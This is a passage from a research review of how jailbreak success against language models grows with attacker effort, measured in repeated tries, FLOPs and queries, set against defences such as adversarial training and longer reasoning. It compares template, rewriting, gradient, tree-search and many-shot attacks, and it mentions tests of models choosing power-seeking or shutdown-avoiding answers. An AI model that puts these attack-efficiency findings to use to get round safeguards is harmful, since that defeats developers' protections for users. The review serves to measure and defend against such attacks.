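Repeated tries also magnify the mistakes of an automated judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in a run of 100 about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, with the same wording and an ordinary randomness setting. In their main test, with one try per request, none had succeeded. After 100 tries, a judge that only looked for the usual phrases of refusal counted success on all 50 requests, while one that also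 assessed how specific and convincing the answers were counted 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Even the lower figure shows that one refusal is weak evidence of what a model will do on the hundredth request, but the measured success curve depends heavily on the judge.

### Disagreement about the far end of the curve

Whether the power law continues matters a great deal to a defender. If it does, each further halving of the share of requests that remain unbroken multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs. If the decline becomes exponential instead, some number of queries will be enough to break practically every request.

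Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that both occur. Their formula for the unbroken share after k tries is

C k^(−ν) e^(−μk),

where C, ν and μ are constants. The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and a power law remains. If even the safest request keeps some fixed chance of producing a violation, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. With a minimum chance of 1% per try, that factor alone shrinks the unbroken share about 23,000-fold over 1,000 tries.

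Halder and colleagues found that when they repeated plain requests to small open models, success grew slowly, as a polynomial in the number of queries. When they added text that an automated search had optimised to weaken refusals, growth became exponential on Llama 3.2 3B but stayed close to a power law on GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

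Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the constant exponent and the exponential ending. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps until random thermal motion carries them over a barrier. Here the trap is refusal, and part of the barrier's height depends only on the request, while the rest depends on the new random change the attacker makes to the prompt on each try. Every extra unit of height divides the chance of a violation by e, about 2.7. Five numbers describe the whole curve for a given language model: the typical size of each part, how much each varies between requests, and how closely the two vary together.

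Each request has an effective barrier, averaged over the random changes, and Biroli found that these barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests. This is the main difference from SABER. Extremely high barriers are rarer on a bell curve than under SABER's Beta distribution, so very hard requests become scarce faster and the exponent rises with the logarithm of N.

To test this, Biroli attacked two instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 requests. One run used 100 random changes per request and sampled 300 answers to each changed version. A separate run used 10,000 changes with one answer each. A smaller test used 100 requests on three other open models with up to 9 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. Under a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

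Biroli fitted the five numbers to the first run and used them to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000 tries, to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. A Beta fit like SABER's was off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9 on the two models. The difference between the two methods is small when forecasting to only ten times as many tries as in the data, which is probably why SABER did well.

Biroli attributes the exponential ending to the finite size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once all the others have broken, the curve describes only that one. Its chance of surviving falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the bend moved to larger N as the subsets grew. It would have stayed in place if it were a property of the language model. This could also explain the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues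 noticed in Llama 3 8B, where all 159 requests broke.

A judge that wrongly flags harmless answers can also distort the curve. When Biroli checked answers by hand, only 14% of those the main judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. Among the checked answers to the 20 hardest requests, 97 had been flagged only by the main judge, and two of those were harmful. The main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests, so even a request that the model always refused would soon have counted as broken.

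The subset test is good evidence about the attack that Biroli ran, which used only random noise. It is not conclusive for the attacks that Halder and colleagues studied, because optimised text might really raise the chance of a violation on every request. Running the optimised attacks on test sets of several sizes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Biroli's experiments were also partly artificial. Biroli added most of the noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which only someone with the model's weights can change. Randomly changing the prompt's characters instead, which Biroli tested on one model, gave curves of the same general form but with different constants. For each model, Biroli chose the strength of the noise so that a typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of tries. The results are therefore much more informative about the shape of the curve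 than about how secure any of these models is.

### Whether failures run out

Under the strictest labels, which required both judges to agree, 39 of Biroli's 400 requests failed on all 10,000 tries with the smaller Qwen model, and 43 did with the larger one. Biroli treats these requests as censored results. The fitting procedure uses the probability that such a request would show no success, so each one raises the estimated barriers without determining the height of its own.

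Discarding every request with fewer than three successes would be simpler. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, it would have made the estimated typical chance of success per try about 13% instead of 6%, because it would have removed the requests with the lowest success rates.

The curve cannot show whether these survivors would ever break. The Beta distribution and Biroli's bell curve both predict that all of them would, given enough tries, but only because both assume that every request has some chance above zero. The experiments did not establish this. It is true in a narrow sense for a model that samples from its whole vocabulary, since every possible answer then has some probability. But 10,000 tries can hardly distinguish a chance of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 10⁵⁰, even though the two have very different consequences. A request with a chance of 1 in 50,000 would survive that many tries 82%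 of the time.

The far end of the curve is also based on little data. In the worked example, about 4% of requests remain unbroken after 10,000 tries, which would be six or seven requests in a set of 159. Even if those few were impossible to break in practice, the curve up to that point would look much the same.

If the judge is sound, a steadily rising curve at least shows that more tries kept producing new failures throughout the range tested. A flat curve is harder to interpret. It could mean that the remaining requests are safe, that the attack is poorly suited to them, or that the researchers stopped sampling, as with Claude 3 Opus.

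Biroli also concludes that if two models have the same average barrier, the one with the wider spread is easier to break with a few tries, because more of its requests have low barriers, but harder to break completely, because more of them have very high ones. Ranking the two by a single success rate would therefore give different results depending on the number of tries allowed. A developer who cares mainly about a few catastrophic requests, such as those about weapons, would find it more useful to know which requests have the high barriers.

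### Ordinary use as a search that nobody intends

A released model also faces repeated tries from people who are not attacking it. Suppose a violation occurs once in 100 million ordinary queries. A test with 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of showing one, but a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about ten violations daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before release. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 100 times may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, which a researcher can measure from the model's token probabilities or from many more samples. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger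 set.

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, and −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern.

Suppose that the elicitation probability is 1 in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. The values of −log Q are then 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries divides the value by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a probability of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and a third division gives about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who had seen no violation in tests of 1,000 queries would learn that the first 100,000 were likely to include one that produces a violation about once in 60 tries.

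Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small samples of them to predict how bad the worst query in larger samples would be. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

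Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts in this experiment were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Another experiment came closer to ordinary use, because nobody was attacking the model. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts like those a business might write for a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecast of the highest probability of the bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. This kind of evidence bears more directly on Pope's optimism about training than jailbreaks do. However,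 a choice between two written options may not predict how a model behaves when doing real work.

Jones and colleagues compare their approach with optimising for bad behaviour, as most red-teaming does. Optimisation can find failures so rare that no ordinary user would ever encounter them. It can also miss common failures if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. A forecast from ordinary queries avoids the first problem, but it doesn't cover failures that only an attacker would look for.

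Measuring very small probabilities directly takes many samples, so several groups have looked for shortcuts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two of them on small models. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a version of it that has had less safety training. The blend misbehaves more often than the original, and they use it to estimate the original's rate of misbehavior with a thirtieth of the usual number of samples.

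### Where extrapolation is unsafe

The most obvious problem is how far the forecasts must extrapolate. SABER's main test went ten times beyond its data, and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues went at most a thousand times beyond theirs. Forecasting a single day of a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they could not check it. They also fit their line to only the ten riskiest queries in the test, so one or two unusual queries can tilt it.

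The mix of requests can also change. SABER's α and β describe one attack, one model, one judge and one set of requests, so they may not hold for another set. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A beta test with real users would help make that true at release, but people find new uses for a model and new ways to phrase requests.

The assumption fails most badly when an attacker adapts. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random tries per request to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They needed only 274 to reach the same rate when they put a long series of examples of compliance before each request, a technique other researchers had already published. On its own, the series of examples succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. A defender who had fitted a curve to the first attack could have forecast its success at 10,000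 tries quite accurately and still have overestimated the number of tries an attacker would need by a factor of about 20.

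## Experiments that count the attacker's computing power

Hughes and colleagues cut the number of tries from about 6,000 to 274 by putting a series of examples before every request, which also made each try much longer. If the examples made each prompt about 20 times as long, the attack with fewer tries used roughly as much computing power as the original.

### What goes into the total

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) compares five very different attacks on ten open models by the total FLOPs needed to produce a jailbreak. It uses the standard approximation of two FLOPs per parameter per token, and the total includes any helper model that writes prompts and any judge the attack consults.

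Ehghaghi and colleagues wrote out the cost of one step for three kinds of attack. A template attack wraps the request in a randomly chosen ready-made disguise. Each step costs

2N₁L₁ + 2N₂L₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of parameters in the target and the judge, L₁ is the length of the target's answer in tokens, and L₂ is the length of the text the judge reads. In a rewriting attack, a helper model revises the request after each refusal, which adds a third term of the same form. A gradient attack appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the target's internal calculations to improve it. This adds

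(128 + 3) × 2N₁L₃

to the cost of the template attack, where L₃ is the length of the prompt. The 128 stands for the candidate prompts tested at each step, and the 3 for the backward pass plus some overhead.

Suppose the target has 7 billion parameters and the judge 8 billion, and the three lengths are 250, 2,000 and 100 tokens, which are typical of those the paper reports. A step of the template attack then takes about 36 trillion FLOPs, and a step of the gradient attack takes about 219 trillion, six times as many. The judge accounts for 32 trillion FLOPs in each step. An attacker who reads the answers in person doesn't need a judge, and without it the gradient step uses 53 times as many FLOPs as the template step.

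The paper's totals are lower than these lengths imply. On the smallest model, the template attack broke half the requests using an average of 8.2 trillion FLOPs, which is less than one call to the judge should require. Ratios are therefore safer to use than absolute figures. Running times confirm the gap between the attacks. On a single graphics processor, a run of 200 requests took up to one hour with either of the attacks that use less compute and three to ten hours with the gradient attack.

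### Jailbreaks that cost nothing to copy

Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that copying a jailbreak from the internet takes no computing power, so it counts as an attack of zero FLOPs. Two of their five attacks start from ready-made prompts or suffixes, and the total leaves out the computing power used to make them. They think this matters little in practice because developers will probably block published jailbreaks in newer models.

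Later evidence partly supports them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play, on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. At most 0.17% of the roughly 47,000 attempts on each model succeeded. But Timm and colleagues built their universal jailbreaks mostly from public techniques, so a published trick that no longer works on its own may still be useful as part of a larger attack.

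Counting FLOPs can show that a defence makes attacks harder even when their success rate barely changes. The strongest attack that Boreiko and colleagues tested, a random search for a suffix inside a hand-written template, succeeded on 89% of requests on average. A filter that rejects prompts with very unusual pairs of neighbouring tokens cut this to zero. When the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the success rate recovered to 82%. But in the one example for which they report both FLOP counts, the adapted attack used about 60 times as many FLOPs as the original.

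The FLOP count still left out some of the effort. The first adapted versions were weaker, and the researchers settled on the final one after discussing it with the attack's inventors. Another attacker might not be able to get that advice.

### Plotting risk against computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their attacks on ten open models, with up to ten steps per request. Their risk-compute curves plot the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded after each step against the average FLOPs spent per request up to that point. A request adds no more FLOPs once the attack succeeds.

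Two numbers summarise each curve. The first, C@0.5, is the average FLOPs per request when the attack has succeeded on half the requests. The second, average efficiency, uses the area under the curve to measure how much risk the attacker gains per FLOP. The printed formula would give a plain average success rate, but the published values are per trillion FLOPs. Average efficiency is useful when an attack never succeeds on half the requests. On one model, neither the rewriting attack nor the gradient attack reached half, but the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient.

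That model belongs to Tulu 3, an open family whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The base model has had no safety training. The developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. The table gives each version's C@0.5 as a multiple of the base model's.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
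|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After example answers | 5.7 | half not reached | half not reached |
| After preferences | 4.4 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| After checkable rewards | 2.8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

All three attacks needed the most effort after the first stage of training, but by the end the template attack needed about half as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. The last change under the gradient attack is within the margin of error. Counting FLOPs adds little to this comparison, because the four versions are the same size and a step of a given attack takes about the same compute on each. The template attack's success rate after ten steps shows the same decline in resistance, rising from 50% to 67% and then 90%.

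The paper records "half not reached" as infinite effort, but the search was short, so these results show only that reaching half would take more effort than was tried. The gradient attack tested at most 1,280 candidates per request. Boreiko and colleagues allowed the same attack 500 steps of 512 candidates each, which is 200 times as many.

A pair of Qwen3 models provides a more direct test of Pope's expectation that training against known failures also removes unknown ones. The developers gave one model extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. This raised C@0.5 by 16% for the template attack and by 43% for the rewriting attack. But the gradient attack, whose strings look nothing like ordinary language, succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36%. One pair of small models is too little evidence to settle the question, but here the protection did not carry over to a different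 kind of search.

The extra training also protected the model much more on some subjects than on others. Under the template attack, C@0.5 for the safety-trained model was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack gained more risk per FLOP on the safety-trained model than on the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some kinds of harm much better than others. Because protection varies by subject, an average over all subjects can overstate the effort needed by an attacker who wants help with hacking.

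### When success levels off

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four families of attack on one FLOPs axis: optimisation, rewriting by a model, repeated sampling, and genetic search, which breeds new prompts from the best old ones. They fitted the results with a saturating exponential, a curve that usually has the form

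S(C) = S_max (1 − e^(−C/C₀)).

Here S is the success score after C FLOPs, S_max is a ceiling, and C₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. The score reaches 63% of the ceiling at C₀ and 95% at 3C₀, after which further computing adds little.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on prompting tended to need less computing power than those based on optimisation. Prompting also improved the attack more when both kinds started from the same state. Boreiko and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with optimisation much more successful than attacks driven by language models. Their best attack used a hand-written template, but the gradient attack succeeded on 24% of requests without one, compared with 13% for the rewriting attack. Their settings may explain some of the disagreement, since they limited the rewriting attack to three rounds in each of 20 parallel conversations. The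 ranking of attack families probably depends on how well each one has been tuned.

A saturating fit assumes that the success rate has a ceiling, and fitting to a short test can put that ceiling far too low. In the earlier example with Beta-distributed difficulty, success reaches 74% after 100 tries and 96% after 10,000. A saturating exponential fitted to the first 100 tries would level off at about 70%.

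Even when an attack really does stop making progress, another may still succeed. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on 200 harmful requests, allowing each attack up to 100 queries per request. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, an attack that evolves a varied collection of prompts succeeded on none of the requests. Another, which rewrites the request and embeds it in a new scenario, succeeded on 97% of them, in an average of seven queries. The first attack's failure was not predictable from its results on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, where it succeeded on 96% of the same requests.

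Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared gradient attacks on a model with half a billion parameters and used the resulting prompts on one with 8 billion. The success rate rose quickly at first, then leveled off at 15%. They attribute this plateau to both the quality of the prompts and the robustness of the larger model, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Attacking the larger model directly would help separate them.

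### Successes that come early

Franco found a related pattern within single attacks and concludes that the easy successes come first and deeper searches gain the attacker little. The study covered 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. In the strongest attack, a helper model grows a tree of prompts, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. This attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, a newer model added in a later round. On both Fable models, slightly more than half the successes came at the first step.

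The tree was only three steps deep, however. If all three steps had been equally productive, the first would have supplied a third of the successes, so the observed decline is moderate. (It is probably steeper per query, since later steps of a tree search usually send more prompts.)

Plain repetition would also produce early successes when requests differ in difficulty, because the easy ones break first. In Franco's counts by step for Fable 5.1, which do not exactly match the confirmed totals, 4.7% of requests broke at the first step and 8.6% had broken by the third. If the chance of success per try varied across requests according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.05 and β = 1, repetition would break 4.8% on the first try and 8.6% by the third. An attacker who kept trying would then break 23% of requests within 100 tries and 39% within 10,000.

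This means that many failures may remain to be found after the early successes. It isn't a forecast for Fable 5.1, because a step in a tree search is not an independent try, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* found that different attacks distribute the chance of success differently across requests.

Franco's other results show that the tree search missed requests that other attacks could break. Among requests about fraud and other crime, it broke 115 on Fable 5.1, while a single persuasive rewording broke 160, so the tree search missed at least 45 breakable requests. On Opus 4.8, a rewriting attack with up to 12 rounds in eight parallel conversations broke 134 cybersecurity requests, compared with 83 for the tree search.

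The rewriting attack may have stopped too soon. A fast automated scorer ended each search once it flagged an answer as harmful, but on Opus 4.8 the panel of judges confirmed only 15.5% of those flagged answers. This implies about 1,800 of the 4,346 searches ended on an answer the panel rejected. Those requests count as unbroken even though the attack did not keep searching. The same problem flattened two of Hughes and colleagues' curves.

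Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of attempts across the tree search and the persuasive rewording combined. When Franco excludes empty replies, the tree search succeeds about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's advantage against this attack to its declining to answer more often. But an empty reply is still a failed attempt for the attacker, so the unadjusted rates better reflect effort.

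### The case for counting calls to the target

He and colleagues argue that the main budget should be queries to the target, with calls to helper models reported separately. Every attack has to query the target, and anyone can count the queries, even for a closed model. A provider may also notice repeated attempts and suspend the attacker's account, a risk that private computing does not carry.

As in the earlier comparisons, the ranking of attacks depended on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for random changes to the prompt. Within 100 queries, the random changes succeeded on 96.0% and the tree search on 91.5%. A simpler attack, which uses eight fixed templates, no helper model and at most eight queries per request, succeeded on an average of 91% of requests across five models.

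The attack that succeeded on 97% of requests to gpt-oss-120b needed about four queries on average across the five models. It saved queries by having a helper model rewrite the prompt up to ten times before sending it to the target. Counting only queries to the target would therefore understate the attacker's effort. No attack that relied on a helper was the most efficient in both target calls and helper calls.

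He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out prompt length, the price of access and the labour of writing templates by hand. Their average number of queries also depends on the test's limit of 100 queries per request, because a request the attack fails to break counts as 100. An attack that breaks nothing therefore scores 100, and would score 200 if it still broke nothing under a doubled limit.

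Whether FLOPs or queries are the better unit of effort depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone with a downloaded copy can query it unobserved as often as their hardware allows, so FLOPs are the natural unit. Someone attacking a commercial service may have plenty of computing power but only a few accounts, so queries are likely to be the scarcer resource.

### What counts as a success

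All these measures stop at the first success, so they depend on what the judge accepts. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with three automated judges. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time under the judge that looked only for phrases of refusal, but 2.7% of the time under the judge that also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first among the attacks under one judge and last under the other. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English.

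Scaling down all of a lenient judge's figures would not correct for its leniency either. The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, recorded a 0% success rate for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while the judge of specificity recorded 37%.

Some attacks also produce answers that don't count towards the result. In the main test, the rewriting attack could generate 25 answers per request, but the researchers chose from only the last five. A harmful answer from an earlier round could go unrecorded, which would make the attack seem to need more effort than it did.

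The opposite error can occur when the judge does not see the original request. Ehghaghi and colleagues showed their judge only the rewritten prompt. In one of their examples, the original request was for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the helper model had turned it into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Their figures for the rewriting attack may therefore understate the effort it takes.

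Franco kept all five judges' votes, so we can see how the threshold affects the results. Over the two attacks that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 failed on 10.4% of attempts and Fable 5.1 on 9.9% if one vote was enough to count as a failure. When four votes were required, the order reversed, with Opus 4.8 at 5.8% and Fable 5.1 at 8.2%. Franco also used a newer helper model against Fable 5.1, so part of its higher rate may come from a stronger attacker. Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate at every threshold.

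## How effort changes with model size and spending on defence

Released models differ in size, training and safeguards, so comparing them rarely shows why one takes more effort to break than another. Several groups have instead varied one thing at a time: the target's size, the computing power spent defending it, or the attacker's ability. Most of these experiments use small open models, and the most thorough one mainly uses classifiers rather than chatbots.

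### What size alone changes

The broadest study of model size is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). It covered ten models from Pythia, an open family built for research, and several from Qwen2.5, a more capable family. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

Most of the models were turned into classifiers, which only choose between two labels, and each was trained on one of six tasks. Some tasks used ordinary text, such as deciding whether an email was spam or which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful. Others were simple comparisons, such as whether two passwords matched. Even the smallest classifier labelled 98% of the emails correctly, which made it possible to compare models of very different sizes. In a seventh task, chat models had to refuse harmful requests, and only those with at least 3 billion parameters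 refused more than 90% of them before any attack.

All three attacks in the study add a short string of tokens to the input. One picks the tokens at random, another uses the model's gradients to choose them, and the third, BEAST, builds the string token by token without gradients. An attack succeeds on a classifier if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. Gleave (2024) called the pattern "a mess" in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the work. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. Among the Qwen2.5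 classifiers, larger models did better at judging harmfulness but not at recognising spam.

The result was clearer for the chat models, where attack success fell steadily as size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is probably because developers had given the chat models safety training, which the classifiers lacked. But safety training does not always produce such a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies with differing results. One found that chat models trained on human feedback became harder to red-team between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters. Another found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A third tested the attack that Hughes and colleagues combined with random changes, and found that larger models needed fewer examples of compliance before they complied too.

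Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 chat models, ranging from half a billion to 7 billion parameters. The computing power needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the gradient attack, but only 2.8-fold for the template attack and 2.5-fold for the rewriting attack. After ten steps, the gradient attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% to the largest, while the template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest.

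Part of the 20-fold increase in FLOPs comes from running a larger model at every step. By the formula given earlier, one gradient step takes about five times as many FLOPs on the larger model, or about 15 times as many if the attacker needs no judge. The number of steps therefore rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 4. Size makes gradient attacks harder, but by much less than the rise in FLOPs, and it makes hardly any difference to an attacker who has a list of ready-made templates.

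### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the successful and near-successful attacks, paired with the correct answers. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. They strengthened the attack as training went on because the early version soon stopped working.

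On several tasks, five rounds cut the gradient attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total FLOPs, because each round used more compute.

Howe and colleagues also tested the models on attacks not used in training, which bears on Pope's expectation that training against known failures removes unknown ones. Training against the gradient attack protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. They then moved the gradient attack's string from the end of the prompt to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, as Pope might hope, but small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the start of the prompt.

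To find an exchange rate between attack and defence, one first needs to know how success grows with the attacker's computing power. Howe and colleagues found a regular pattern, which they write as

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ κᵃ,

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attack compute, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the odds. Going from 2% to 50% success multiplies the odds by 49, which would take about 2,400 times as much compute. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra compute bought the attacker less.

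Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attack needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against defence compute on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means that doubling the defence compute doubles the compute the attack needs. The slope was below 1 at every model size they studied, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. The slope was lower still when the attacker used a method or position that the model had not trained against.

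Gleave, a co-author of the study, had earlier described the exchange as one for one, but added that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than an attack. To illustrate how these combine with invented numbers, suppose the slope is 0.8 and an attack on one input takes 10¹⁵ FLOPs after 10¹⁸ FLOPs of adversarial training.

| Defence compute (FLOPs) | Attack compute per input (FLOPs) | Attack cost as a share of defence cost |
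|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 1/1,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | about 1/1,600 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ | about 1/2,500 |

The ratio gets worse for the developer as spending increases. To make the attack 100 times as expensive, the developer would have to spend 316 times as much. However, the developer pays for the defence once per model, while the attacker pays for each input. In the first row, a thousand attacks cost as much as the defence. The developer loses this advantage if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because the attacker pays for it only once.

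The ratio also doesn't determine whether attackers give up. If a dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the hundredfold increase in spending on defence would raise the developer's cost from $1 to $100 and the cost of an attack from 0.1 cents to 4 cents, an increase few attackers would notice.

### Does the balance shift as models grow?

Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. In their plots, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, which means the attacker needs more compute relative to the defender. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They present this as an extrapolation, and their evidence comes from small classifiers with one kind of defence.

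Canale reanalysed public data on the Pythia models using a method fixed in advance. The adversarial training compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much adversarial training. Every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so original training compute is proportional to N. Relative to original training compute, the compute needed for defence would fall by about 60% with each tenfold increase in size.

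An attack with a fixed number of steps takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large, while the defence takes only four times as much, so the ratio of attack to defence compute rises 2.5-fold in the defender's favour. This supports the extrapolation by Howe and colleagues, but the result covers one kind of attack on one family of classifiers, and the number of training rounds varied with model size.

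Canale also gives a mathematical reason to distrust such fits. Suppose the cost of defence is a sum of several power laws, perhaps because different kinds of failure need different training. The term with the largest exponent may be negligible in small models, but it eventually dominates as models grow. For example, if the cost is n^0.5 + 0.01n^1.2, where n is size relative to the smallest model, the measured exponent is about 0.51 for the smallest model, 0.53 for one ten times as large, and 1.1 for one 10,000 times as large. By then, defence takes a growing share of the budget. An exponent measured on small models can therefore be too low for large ones, though Canale proves that under this assumption it is never too high.

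Every email in the spam task has a correct label, which avoids the disagreements between judges that complicate tests of chatbots. The classifier results apply most directly to the filters that some developers place around a chatbot, because they also sort text into two groups.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also defend a model by using more computing power when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and the developer can set how much reasoning they do. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks. They changed only the amount of reasoning. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks and no warning about the type of attack.

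Many of the tests used artificial tasks with one correct answer. For example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour. It succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

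Longer reasoning had a similar effect when the model read web pages that contained hidden instructions. In most settings, attack success fell to zero. But with very little reasoning, some attacks failed because the model could not work out what the attacker wanted, so a little more reasoning made it more vulnerable at first.

Longer reasoning gave mixed results on realistic harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues tried 35 fixed, published jailbreaks on each of 60 requests, and the worst tenth of the answers improved almost steadily as the target reasoned longer. But when an AI attacker could revise its prompt up to 25 times, it usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned.

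The researchers attribute this to the grading. The attacker often turned a harmful request into an innocent question about the same subject. The target could answer that question without breaking its rules, but the grader judged the answer against the original request and counted it as a success. This explanation is plausible, and it implies a limit to longer reasoning, which helps a model apply a clear rule but can't clarify a rule that leaves dual-use information in doubt. If the answer to the innocent question is still useful to the attacker, they have got what they wanted with little effort.

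Testing with human attackers gives the most direct measure of effort. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
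| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

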